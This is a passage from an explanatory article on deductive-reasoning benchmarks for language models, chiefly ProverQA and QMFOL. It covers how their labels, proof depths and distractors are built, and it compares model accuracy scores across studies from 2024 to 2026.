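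Some goals are Uncertain by design. Zheng and colleagues build premises that establish only that at least one of several alternatives holds, then choose one alternative as the goal. Any distractors must leave that goal Uncertain. Zheng and colleagues define a distractor as a rule that does not change the label of any possible goal. Taken literally, this definition allows only rules that the premises already entail, because adding any other rule would change that rule's own label to True. In practice, it is enough to check the goal that the problem will use, as ProverGen does.

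### Why ProverQA's logic is decidable

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that first-order logic is undecidable, but some restricted forms of it are decidable. One is monadic first-order logic, in which every predicate applies to a single individual, as "is a poet" does. The standard source for its decidability is Leopold Löwenheim's 1915 paper *On Possibilities in the Calculus of Relatives*.

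With k one-place predicates, each either true or false of an individual, there are at most 2ᵏ kinds of individual. Formulas that use only these predicates cannot distinguish two individuals of the same kind, so a countermodel needs only one individual of each kind. If a goal has a countermodel, it therefore has one with at most 2ᵏ individuals, and a program can in principle check every situation up to that size.

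All the ProverQA examples that Qi and colleagues print use only one-place predicates. Sawyer's problem has eight, so there are 256 possible combinations of truth values for him. The fact about Alice doesn't affect the goal, so a program can decide the label by checking these 256 cases. Problems like this one don't need a timeout to justify an Uncertain label.

Prover9 may still run forever on such problems, because decidability means only that some algorithm always gives an answer, and a general-purpose prover may use a different method. A generator can solve this by also searching for countermodels up to the known limit.

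Adding even one unrestricted two-place predicate makes the logic undecidable. Rabern and colleagues keep their logic decidable by allowing two-place predicates but only two variables, so their sentences can describe relations, as in "A donkey kicked a monkey that kicked it".

### A correct label with a shorter proof

ProverQA groups its problems by reasoning depth, but a correct label does not guarantee that the recorded depth is correct. Suppose a problem has the fact a, the rules a → b, b → c and c → d, and the goal d, so that the proof takes three steps. If a distractor adds the rule a → d, the goal can be proved in one step. The goal is still True, so the label passes the check, but the generator still records a depth of three.

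*Certify What You Plant* (2026) argues that a verified label and a valid proof do not show that the proof's steps are necessary. It lists ProverGen among earlier generators and notes that generators which build a problem around a proof do not check which steps are required.

One way to detect a shortcut is to search forwards from the facts. The program first collects everything that follows in one step, then everything that follows from the enlarged set in one more step, and stops when it reaches the goal:

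| Round | New conclusions without a → d | New conclusions with a → d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b and d |
| 2 | c | search has ended |
| 3 | d | search has ended |

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) defines the depth of a goal that cannot be proved as the round in which the search runs out of new conclusions. Depth therefore means something different for an Uncertain goal, which has no proof steps to count.

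A search can take fewer rounds than the proof has steps. If a goal depends on two conditions that each take one step to derive, the proof has three steps but the search takes two rounds. To compare its result with ProverQA's recorded depth, a program would have to find the proof with the fewest steps. It would also need to handle negation, exclusive or and reasoning by cases, since a search limited to simple if-then steps could miss a shorter proof. Prover9's own proof can't be used instead, because it may not be the shortest and its steps apply to formulas that Prover9 has rewritten in a standard form.

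The result also depends on what counts as a step. Qi and colleagues define hard problems as those with six to nine steps, but the hard example they print, about a dog named Buster, has a five-step proof. One step uses the rule that well-trained dogs are obedient and have good manners to conclude only that Buster is obedient. The proof would have six steps if separating obedience from good manners counted as a step.

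A test that needs less computation is to remove one premise at a time and use the prover to check whether the goal still follows. In the example with the shortcut, d still follows without b → c, so the three-step proof is not the only one. This test can show that another proof exists but not whether it is shorter. Arkoudas and Batzoglou ruled out such alternative proofs in their randomly generated problems by requiring every premise to be necessary, a condition that ProverQA's distractors would violate.

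### The prover's code and input

Even the guarantee about formulas holds only if Prover9 works correctly and interprets its input as the generator intended. By default, Prover9 treats a name that begins with a lower-case letter from u to z as a variable, and applies the formula to everyone. So musician(alice) means that Alice is a musician, but musician(wendy) means that everyone is. Adding musician(wendy) to Sawyer's problem as a distractor would make Sawyer a musician and the premises contradictory, so every goal would have a vacuous proof. Names that begin with a capital letter, as in the formulas Qi and colleagues print, avoid this problem under the default settings.

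Prover9 also has no built-in symbol for exclusive or, and a mistake in converting exclusive or to a negated equivalence would affect every problem that uses it.

Errors in Prover9's search are less of a concern because other programs can check its results. Prooftrans, a tool that comes with Prover9, can export a proof in more detail for another program to verify. A countermodel is easier to check, since a short program can evaluate each premise and the goal in it. Running a second prover, such as Vampire, on the same formulas would guard against a bug in either prover, but both would receive any error the conversion had introduced.

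## Model scores on ProverQA since its release

### The original test

Qi and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on all 1,500 problems, with two worked examples at the start of each prompt. In one version of the test, the examples gave only the answers. In the other, they also included the reasoning, and the model was asked to write out its own reasoning before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the models' names, 70B means 70 billion parameters, a measure of size.

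| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.2 | 83.6 | 56.4 | 42.8 |
| Mistral Large | 92.6 | 75.8 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87.6 | 66.8 | 47.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4 | 73.2 | 46.8 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 51.0 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 46.6 | 33.6 | 39.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B did no better on the hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning than random guessing among the three labels, which would be right a third of the time. Each level has 500 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way, and the order of the models that scored between 46.8% and 52.2% is uncertain.

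Chain-of-thought prompting added 12.9 points on average on easy problems, 8.4 on medium ones and 3.9 on hard ones. The effect on hard problems varied widely between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 13.6 points and Llama 3.1 8B losing 5.4. Qi and colleagues suggest that something other than the ability to write out reasoning limits accuracy on hard problems. Written reasoning also helps only if its steps are correct, and a weak model has many chances to make a mistake in a proof of six to nine steps.

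On PrOntoQA, the benchmark built from chains of concepts, GPT-4o answered every question correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.2%. PrOntoQA could no longer distinguish between the best models of 2024, but ProverQA's hard level could. Template problems were not always easier than ProverQA's, since GPT-4o scored 67.3% on ProofWriter and 79.4% on ProverQA's medium level.

Scores also depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. With five instead of two, GPT-4o rose to 55.0% on hard problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61.0%, but the two smallest models lost 2.4 and 3.8 points.

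One of the examples in the original prompt contains a faulty premise. Its reasoning first establishes that a woman named Paola is not skilled in mathematics. The next premise is that she is either skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, "but surprisingly, she is actually both". The reasoning leaves out the last clause and concludes that she is artistically inclined because she is not skilled in mathematics. Read literally, the premises contradict each other, but the sentence was probably meant to express an inclusive or. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether this example affected the scores.

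### Small and inexpensive models in 2026

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five newer models on 210 of the hard problems, 70 for each label. These problems have 18.4 premises on average. Most of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and all five used some form of built-in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering.

| Model | Built-in reasoning | Answer only | Chain-of-thought |
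|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | on | 76.2 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | high effort | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | low effort | 71.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | high effort | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | provider's default | 49.0 | 59.0 |
| Average | | 65.4 | 65.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting made no difference on average, probably because these models already reason before answering. Individual models' scores changed by up to ten points, but with 210 problems, each score has a margin of error of six or seven points.

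With the same chain-of-thought prompt, the five models averaged 80.9% on FOLIO, 87.0% on ProofWriter and 99.5% on PrOntoQA. Their average was lowest on ProverQA's hard level.

Canoğlu and Qara also had the models write a structured proof before choosing a label. Average accuracy was again 65.0%. On problems labeled True or False, the models answered Uncertain 47.4% of the time and gave the opposite label only 1.4% of the time. They were right on 92.6% of the Uncertain problems but only 51.1% of the others. A low score on ProverQA therefore mostly reflects proofs that a model failed to find, and the same models would score higher on a test set with more Uncertain problems. A pipeline that passed the undecided problems to Prover9 raised average accuracy to 78.8%, so a prover could find some of the missing proofs.

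### How much the worked examples matter

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, used ProverQA to test how altering the worked examples in a prompt affects accuracy. They added distractors to the examples and shuffled their premises but left the reasoning and answers unchanged, so the examples were still correct. The table gives accuracy on hard problems with no examples, with eight original examples and with eight altered ones. The scores with examples are averages over five runs.

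| Model | No examples | Eight original | Eight altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |

Qwen3.5 27B scored half a point lower when every example was altered, which is no more than the variation between runs. Qwen2.5 14B lost the most, 6.9 points. These losses are modest compared with what Qiu and colleagues found in sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a sentence as positive or negative. When they rewrote the examples to change their sentiment and updated the labels to match, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from about 99% to 66%.

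Having examples at all made a larger difference for some models. Eight original examples raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 16.7 points, and the altered ones raised it by 11.4. Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher without examples. Perhaps the older models learned from the examples how to set out a proof, which the newer ones could already do.

Qwen3.5 27B scored 12 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B with the same examples, even though it is much smaller and had its built-in reasoning turned off. It scored 98.0% on easy problems and 92.1% on medium ones. By 2026, a fairly small open model could solve most ProverQA problems under these conditions.

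The test by Qiu and colleagues was probably easier than the original one by Qi and colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B scored 58.3% without any examples, compared with 46.8% in the original test, which gave it two, so the number of examples cannot explain the higher score. The newer test's questions may have lacked distractors. Qiu and colleagues call them "clean", the word they also use for examples without added distractors, and GPT-4o's scores rose when Qi and colleagues removed the distractors. A single ranking of scores from both studies would therefore be misleading.

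### When the model also receives the formulas

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave models each premise both in English and as a formula. This makes the task easier in one respect, because a model that can read the formula does not have to work out whether an "or" is inclusive or exclusive.

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on ProverQA by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and used a solver to check individual proof steps. After training, Qwen3-8B averaged 92.6% on hard problems. They describe this model's accuracy on ProverQA as close to saturation, meaning it has little room left to improve.

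The problems can still be hard when given only as formulas. Across all three levels, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 46.3% before training and 54.0% after it. GLM-Z1-9B, a model of similar size with built-in reasoning, rose from 71.8% to 89.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same models on the English alone, so their results cannot show how much of ProverQA's difficulty comes from interpreting the sentences.

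### Current frontier models

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published ProverQA scores for the leading companies' flagship models. Results from related tests suggest that these models would do well.

In one such test, *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* evaluates eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on problems from the Prolog generator described earlier. All eight scored close to 100% on shallow problems, and GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16. ProverQA's longest proofs have nine steps. However, the Prolog problems are written in code and lack ProverQA's exclusive or, so these results can only suggest how the same models would do on ProverQA.

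*HyperLogic* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark, reports that three frontier models scored within three points of one another on five of seven existing benchmarks for reasoning in natural language. If ProverQA is also near saturation for such models, their scores would be little help in judging which one reasons better. Errors in the labels would then matter more, because they could account for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

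### Fine-tuning on generated problems

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their separate set of 5,000 generated problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on 5,000 ProofWriter problems and on 1,001 FOLIO problems. The first three columns of scores are for ProverQA.

| Training data | Easy | Medium | Hard | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
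| none | 75.6 | 46.6 | 33.6 | 79.6 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| ProverGen | 97.0 | 90.6 | 68.2 | 88.4 | 65.7 | 68.6 |
| ProofWriter | 44.6 | 55.0 | 47.2 | 92.0 | 71.7 | 50.0 |
| FOLIO | 53.2 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 63.4 | 42.8 | 70.0 |

Training on ProverGen problems raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 33.6% to 68.2% on the hard level of ProverQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without such training, scored lower, at 56.4%. The training also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the three other datasets by an average of 7.5 points.

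The training and test problems came from the same generator, with similar rules and proofs laid out in the same way. A model can learn that "either … or" in these texts usually excludes "both", or that the next step of a proof often combines one rule with one or two facts. These habits help on ProverQA but may be of little use elsewhere. The large gain on ProverQA therefore reflects both better reasoning and familiarity with the generator's style, in unknown proportions.

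The gains on other datasets are better evidence of transfer. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter use template sentences, so the model could not have gained 8.8 points on each by learning how Llama 3.1 70B phrases a rule. It may still have learned something simpler than deduction, such as when to answer Uncertain.

Two FOLIO problems that Qi and colleagues print show this kind of change:

- **Beijing:** A premise states that the city has hosted both the Summer and Winter Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote that there was no information about a Winter Olympics and answered Uncertain. Afterwards it used the premise and answered True.
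- **Robert Lewandowski:** The premises imply that this footballer no longer plays for Bayern Munich. The model had already reached that conclusion before fine-tuning, but it still answered Uncertain when asked whether he plays there. Afterwards it answered False.

In the second problem, the model had found the proof and failed only to turn its conclusion into the right label.

The five-point gain on FOLIO is also small in absolute terms. It amounts to seven problems if the test set has 140, which fits the reported percentages. Qi and colleagues write that accuracy on FOLIO fluctuated as they added training data, and that they chose 5,000 problems as a good balance between ProverQA and the other datasets. The reported transfer therefore comes from a training set whose size they chose partly for its results on those other datasets.

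The comparison with FOLIO as training data is uneven because the FOLIO set was a fifth of the size and contained no proofs, so the model could not learn from it how to write out its reasoning. ProofWriter is a fairer comparison. Training on it raised the model's score on ProverQA's hard problems by 13.6 points but lowered its score on the easy ones by 31.0. A change in deductive ability alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, so the training probably also changed how readily the model chose each label.

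Zhang and colleagues also found that their training on ProverQA improved accuracy on other benchmarks, from 80.9 to 94.9% on ProofWriter and from 88.9 to 90.8% on FOLIO. As in the earlier experiment, accuracy rose less on FOLIO than on ProofWriter. FOLIO's human-written problems differ more from generated ones in wording and logic, and Zhang and colleagues note that some of them need types of inference that the ProverQA proofs never use.

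Having a different language model write the English for the same logic skeletons would separate reasoning from style more directly. If the fine-tuned model did equally well on the new wording, familiarity with Llama's phrasing could not explain its gains.

### The generator as test-taker

Llama 3.1 70B may have had an advantage in the original test because it wrote the English for ProverQA. A model may interpret its own phrasing more easily, and it may recognize that "skilled at dancing" and "has good dance skills" were meant to state the same fact. However, it did not design the proofs, and it translated the formulas one at a time without having to solve the finished problem.

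The model that wrote the problems had no obvious advantage on the hard level, where it scored 46.8% and four of the other six models did better. It may still have had some advantage, because it might have scored even lower on problems written by another model.

As a rough check, if Llama 3.1 70B had an advantage on its own text, it should do better relative to GPT-4o on ProverQA than on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO. The opposite happened with chain-of-thought prompting, where Llama was 4.4 points behind GPT-4o on ProverQA, averaged over the three levels, and 0.5 points ahead on the other datasets. When the models gave only an answer, Llama was 2.7 points behind on ProverQA and 5.7 points behind on the others, which is consistent with an advantage. The datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to Llama having written ProverQA's text.

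Qi and colleagues also removed the universal rules from 60 problems to test whether models were relying on background knowledge. The results bear on a related possibility, that the model can guess the rules it would have written. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o fell from 68.3 to 45.0%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 65.0 to 53.3%. Llama may have been better at filling in the missing rules, but it got only five more of the 60 altered problems right than GPT-4o did. When the models gave only an answer, Llama's score fell slightly more than GPT-4o's.

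A proper test would have two models each write the English for the same set of skeletons and then solve both versions. Each model would show an advantage if it scored higher on its own version than its general ability and the text's difficulty would predict.

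## Experiments that vary reasoning depth and other sources of difficulty

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.2% on ProverQA's easy level (one or two reasoning steps) to 79.4% on the medium level (three to five) and 50.0% on the hard level (six to nine). The levels differ in more than the number of steps, so reasoning depth may not explain the whole drop.

### What else changes between the levels

Qi and colleagues gave the hard problems both longer proofs and backward inferences. For example, if all violinists read music, then someone who does not read music cannot be a violinist. A drop in accuracy between the medium and hard levels could come from the longer proofs, the backward inferences or both.

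Some hard problems may have no backward step. None of the five steps in the printed proof about the dog Buster applies an if-then rule backwards. Longer proofs also use more rules, so the solver has more text to search at each step.

A different benchmark gives an idea of how much backward inference matters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, used a program to generate 7,000 problems in propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers. Each proof combines one to seven uses of standard argument forms, and its size is the total number of uses. Chen and colleagues compared problems of the same size that did and did not contain a given form, and averaged the differences over the models they tested:

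| Argument form | Pattern | Change in accuracy when present |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | from f1 and f1 → f2 to f2 | +5.7 points |
| Modus tollens | from ¬f2 and f1 → f2 to ¬f1 | −8.0 points |
| Reductio ad absurdum | f1 leads to a contradiction, so ¬f1 | −10.4 points |

Modus tollens is the backward pattern from ProverQA's hard level, so a level that added modus tollens steps would probably be harder even if its proofs were not longer. Researchers could make the same comparison in ProverQA by grouping the hard problems by proof length and by whether their recorded proofs contain a backward step.

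### If every step were equally risky

A simple calculation shows how much of GPT-4o's fall could be due to the number of steps. If a model completes each step correctly with the same probability p, and one mistake ruins the proof, it completes a proof of t steps with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula as a starting point for studying long tasks.

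The table applies it to GPT-4o, using the midpoint of each level's range as the number of steps. The figures are illustrative because problems within a level vary in length. All values except the number of steps are percentages.

| Level | Steps | Score | Implied chance per step | Chance per step, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 94.1 |
| Medium | 4 | 79.4 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
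| Hard | 7.5 | 50.0 | 91.2 | 83.1 |

If GPT-4o had kept its 96.1% chance of getting each step right from the easy level, it would have solved about 74% of the hard problems, but it solved 50%. Having more steps, each with the same chance of error, therefore explains only part of the drop.

The last column corrects for guessing among the three labels. A model that fails to find a proof can still guess, and a random guess is right a third of the time. If the model completes the proof with probability s, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/3, so a score of 50% means it completed only 25% of the proofs. Guessing raises the score more at the hard level, where the model fails more often, so the correction makes the decline per step steeper.

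Models do not guess at random when they miss a proof. Those that Canoğlu and Qara tested on hard problems mostly answered Uncertain, which is correct for all the Uncertain problems and wrong for the rest. The corrected chances also depend on the assumed step counts. If every easy problem had one step and every hard problem nine, the chances would be about 91% and 86%, a much smaller gap.

A model's chance of getting each step right could fall because hard problems contain harder steps, such as backward inferences. It could also fall because a long chain makes even simple steps less reliable. Sinha and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation with a task in which every step is alike. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

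Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more later mistakes than they did with an equally long record without errors. Past errors did not have this effect on models with built-in reasoning. GPT-4o has no built-in reasoning, so its early mistakes may have made its later steps worse. Scores for whole problems cannot distinguish this effect from the effect of harder steps.

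### Removing distractors and restoring the order

Qi and colleagues tested two other sources of difficulty directly. They first removed all distractors from the problems, then also put the remaining premises in the order in which the proof uses them. GPT-4o solved each version with chain-of-thought prompting:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| Without distractors | 94.4 | 82.2 | 57.4 |
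| Without distractors, in proof order | 95.6 | 87.4 | 62.4 |

On the hard level, removing the distractors added 7.4 points and ordering the premises added another 5.0. Both changes made little difference on easy problems, where there is little to search through. Together they reduced the gap between the easy and hard levels by a quarter, from 44.2 to 33.2 points.

When the premises are listed in proof order, the model can usually use the next one in the list without searching for it. In Sawyer's problem, the model has to search because the proof jumps back and forth through the list.

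Applying the earlier calculation to the last row of the table gives a chance per step of 97.0% on easy problems, 96.7% on medium ones and 93.9% on hard ones. The easy and medium figures are now almost equal, as expected if the extra steps in medium problems are of the same kind as those in easy ones. The hard figure is still lower, which is consistent with backward inferences adding difficulty of their own, although longer chains could have the same effect.

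The experiment covers only one model, GPT-4o, and does not show whether ordering the premises would help as much with the distractors still present. Removing distractors also shortens the text, which may account for part of the model's improvement.

### Filling in missing rules

Because ProverQA's rules are meant to agree with common sense, a model could supply a rule from its own knowledge instead of finding it among the premises. When Qi and colleagues removed the universal rules from 60 problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, or from 41 correct answers to 27. They argue that GPT-4o did not rely heavily on its own knowledge, because its score would have stayed roughly the same if it had.

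This conclusion is uncertain because removing a rule can change the right answer. The goal in the problem about Buster is that he is loving, and the label is True. The proof uses two universal rules:

- All dogs that listen to commands and behave properly are well-trained.
- All well-trained dogs are obedient and have good manners.

Without them, nothing in the problem establishes that Buster is obedient, so the proof can't be completed and the goal becomes Uncertain. In Sawyer's problem, the only universal rule is a distractor, so the label stays True when it is removed.

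Qi and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the labels. If they kept the old ones, a model that reasoned perfectly about Buster would answer Uncertain and be marked wrong, while one that assumed well-behaved dogs are obedient would answer True and be marked correct. GPT-4o's lower score would then show that it often did not supply the missing rules, but some of its 27 correct answers could still come from common knowledge. If they recomputed the labels, a perfect reasoner's score would not fall, and GPT-4o's lower score could even mean that it had supplied the missing rules.

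Selecting the problems whose label changes to Uncertain and counting how often a model still gives the old answer would be more informative. Chen and colleagues use another test, which gives the model the question without any premises. GPT-4 answered 40.0% of FOLIO's questions correctly this way, 37.0% of ProofWriter's and 33.7% of JustLogic's, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. This test finds questions that a model can answer from memory, but it would not detect a model that reads Buster's premises and fills in one missing rule.

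### How QMFOL adds depth and width

ProverQA's difficulty levels differ in several ways at once. In QMFOL (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), users can set depth, width, label, number of distractors and topic independently. Width is the number of extra conditions or alternatives that the rules join with "and" or "or". All predicates describe a single individual, and "or" is inclusive.

The program builds the rules for a chosen depth D and width W as follows:

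1. Start with one predicate, N₀.
2. Add a new predicate N₁ and the rule N₀ → N₁, then N₂ and the rule N₁ → N₂, and continue until the chain has D rules.
3. Pick one rule at random. With equal chances, either join a new predicate to its conditions with "and" or join one to its conclusions with "or".
4. Repeat step 3 until the rules contain W such additions.

A predicate can also be negated. The number of rules depends only on D, so increasing the width makes the existing rules longer without adding steps to the chain.

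Here is a small example about plants, with a depth and a width of 2:

| Stage | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of two rules | sunlight → grows | grows → flowers |
| One condition added | (sunlight ∧ water) → grows | grows → flowers |
| One alternative added | (sunlight ∧ water) → grows | grows → (flowers ∨ spreads) |

The two finished rules entail that every plant that gets sunlight and water will flower or spread. Zheng and colleagues call such a statement the implicit rule. Its conditions are the predicates that no rule concludes, and its alternatives are the predicates that no rule uses as a condition. The implicit rule is not among the premises, and a solver has to combine all the rules in the chain to derive it.

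### How the implicit rule yields each label

The program chooses facts that settle some parts of the implicit rule, then forms a goal from the rest. For a particular rose, the possibilities include:

| Label | Facts about the rose | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| True | It gets sunlight and does not spread. | If it gets water, it flowers. |
| False | It gets sunlight and does not spread. | It gets water and does not flower. |
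| Uncertain | It gets sunlight and water. | It flowers. |
| Uncertain | It gets sunlight and flowers. | It gets water. |

In the True case, the facts reduce the implicit rule to "if water, then flowers", which becomes the goal. The False goal is the negation of that statement, so both goals depend on the same proof.

A goal can be Uncertain in two ways. The rose with sunlight and water must flower or spread, but the premises do not determine which. The rose with sunlight that flowers may or may not get water, because a rule about what follows from water does not rule out other ways for a plant to flower. A solver that reads an if-then rule in both directions would wrongly answer True.

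The construction determines the label, so the generator does not need a prover to find it. It does use a prover, Vampire, in the round-trip check after the translation into English.

### Distractors and the grid of settings

QMFOL has two methods for making distractors and picks one at random each time. One copies a rule and replaces one predicate with a new one, which could yield "Every plant that gets sunlight and fertilizer grows". A solver cannot apply this rule to the rose, because no premise establishes that it gets fertilizer. The other method takes one predicate from the problem and links it to between one and four new ones, as in "Every plant that flowers attracts bees or has a scent". This rule does apply to a rose that flowers, but its conclusion doesn't help solve the problem.

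The copied rules are difficult because they look almost the same as the real ones, and a solver has to detect the changed word before it can dismiss them. ProverQA draws the number of distractors at random, while QMFOL sets it exactly.

Zheng and colleagues used the generator to create a benchmark, QMFOLBench, that covers every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Depth | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
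| Width | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Label | True, False, Uncertain |
| Distractors | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Topic | food, animals, university, mathematics |

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 960 settings. The benchmark has three problems for each setting, or 2,880 in total. Each pairing of a depth with a width has 180 problems with the same mix of labels, distractors and topics, so a difference between two pairings cannot come from the mix.

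### Scores on QMFOLBench

Zheng and colleagues tested eight model configurations, including two models with built-in reasoning on and off. The table shows percent accuracy on all problems, on problems with no distractors, on problems with 20 distractors, and on problems with each label.

| Model | All | 0 distractors | 20 distractors | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
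| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 92.2 | 97.2 | 87.8 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 76.6 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2 | 87.7 | 66.1 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.5 | 76.7 | 50.3 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3 | 68.1 | 54.7 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

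The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort remained stable as depth and width rose from 5 to 20. Over the same range, accuracy fell by about 9 points for Qwen3.5 27B and 13 points for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on. These drops combine the effects of depth and width. Turning off GPT-5.4's reasoning lowered its accuracy far more, by 37.1 points over the whole benchmark.

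Greater depth can also make a model generate more text without lowering its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output grew as the problems became more complex, and averaged about 12,500 tokens (word fragments) per problem. GPT-5.4 with high effort averaged only about 2,700, and this number changed little with complexity.

Increasing the number of distractors from 0 to 20 lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by less than one point and Qwen3 32B's by 26.4. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.5 points with reasoning off but only 2.6 with it on. Some answers changed from wrong to right after Zheng and colleagues added distractors.

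Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the extra text alone caused the drop in accuracy, which Qi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o could not show. Twenty distractors add about 600 tokens to a problem. When they added 600 tokens of filler to the problems without distractors, Qwen3 32B scored 75.7%, one point less than without it. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the content of the distracting rules, not their length. However, the filler was plainly irrelevant, so this result is weak evidence about long texts in which every sentence looks useful.

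Most models did best on problems whose correct label was True. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered Uncertain on 87.7% of the False problems, and it still did so on 5.7% with high reasoning effort. Zheng and colleagues believe that models tend to reason forwards to the goal, which works when the goal is True, but a False goal requires them to find a contradiction.

Models may also score lower on False problems partly because the form of the goals makes them harder to judge. In QMFOL, True goals are if-then statements, while False goals join several statements with "and". In one False problem, the goal was that some animal builds nests, has webbed feet and has no stripes. GPT-5.4 with high effort answered Uncertain because it had found no proof that such an animal exists and no proof that none does.

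With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 96.7% of the problems on the university topic but only 77.9% of those on mathematics, although the underlying formulas were the same. It got 16.8% of the mathematics problems wrong but solved the matching problems in all three other topics. Zheng and colleagues found that it tended to use mathematical facts that were not among the premises, as in the problem about Mersenne numbers. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high effort varied by less than 1.5 percentage points between topics.

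The comparison between topics tests the use of outside knowledge more cleanly than Qi and colleagues' removal of rules, because changing the topic replaces the words but keeps the logic and the right answer. The comparison also shows that outside knowledge can lower a score as well as raise it.

### Long chains and large proofs

Some models can follow chains far longer than QMFOL's, at least in the simplest case. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters on chains of plain if-then rules between made-up names. Fourteen of them scored at least 95% at 128 steps.

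However, the right answer in this test is always True, so a model that always answered True would get a perfect score. The seven models without built-in reasoning may have been doing this, because they usually still answered True when Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted an intermediate step. The researchers counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer in that case, and these models almost never gave it. True is defensible here, since contradictory premises entail every goal under classical logic, but the chain test cannot show whether these models followed all 128 steps.

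A single chain also requires no search, since only one rule applies at each point. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search a solver needs before it can tell which next step leads to the goal. The lookahead is 1 when there is only one way forward, however far away the goal is. If two paths start from the same fact and one ends after ten steps, the solver may have to look many steps ahead to choose correctly.

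Training affects how far models can look ahead. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the next step of a proof without writing out its reasoning. The model reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256 when training began with short lookaheads and gradually increased them, but it stalled at about 45% when the training problems covered the full range from the start. Two problems with the same number of steps can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a distractor that opens a false path can make a short proof hard to find.

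The results of *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* seem at first to contradict QMFOL's. GPT-5.5 was still accurate at depth 16, but its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Most of the eight models were close to chance beyond depth 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close to chance at depth 22. As the problems grew, many models answered more often that the goal was unprovable.

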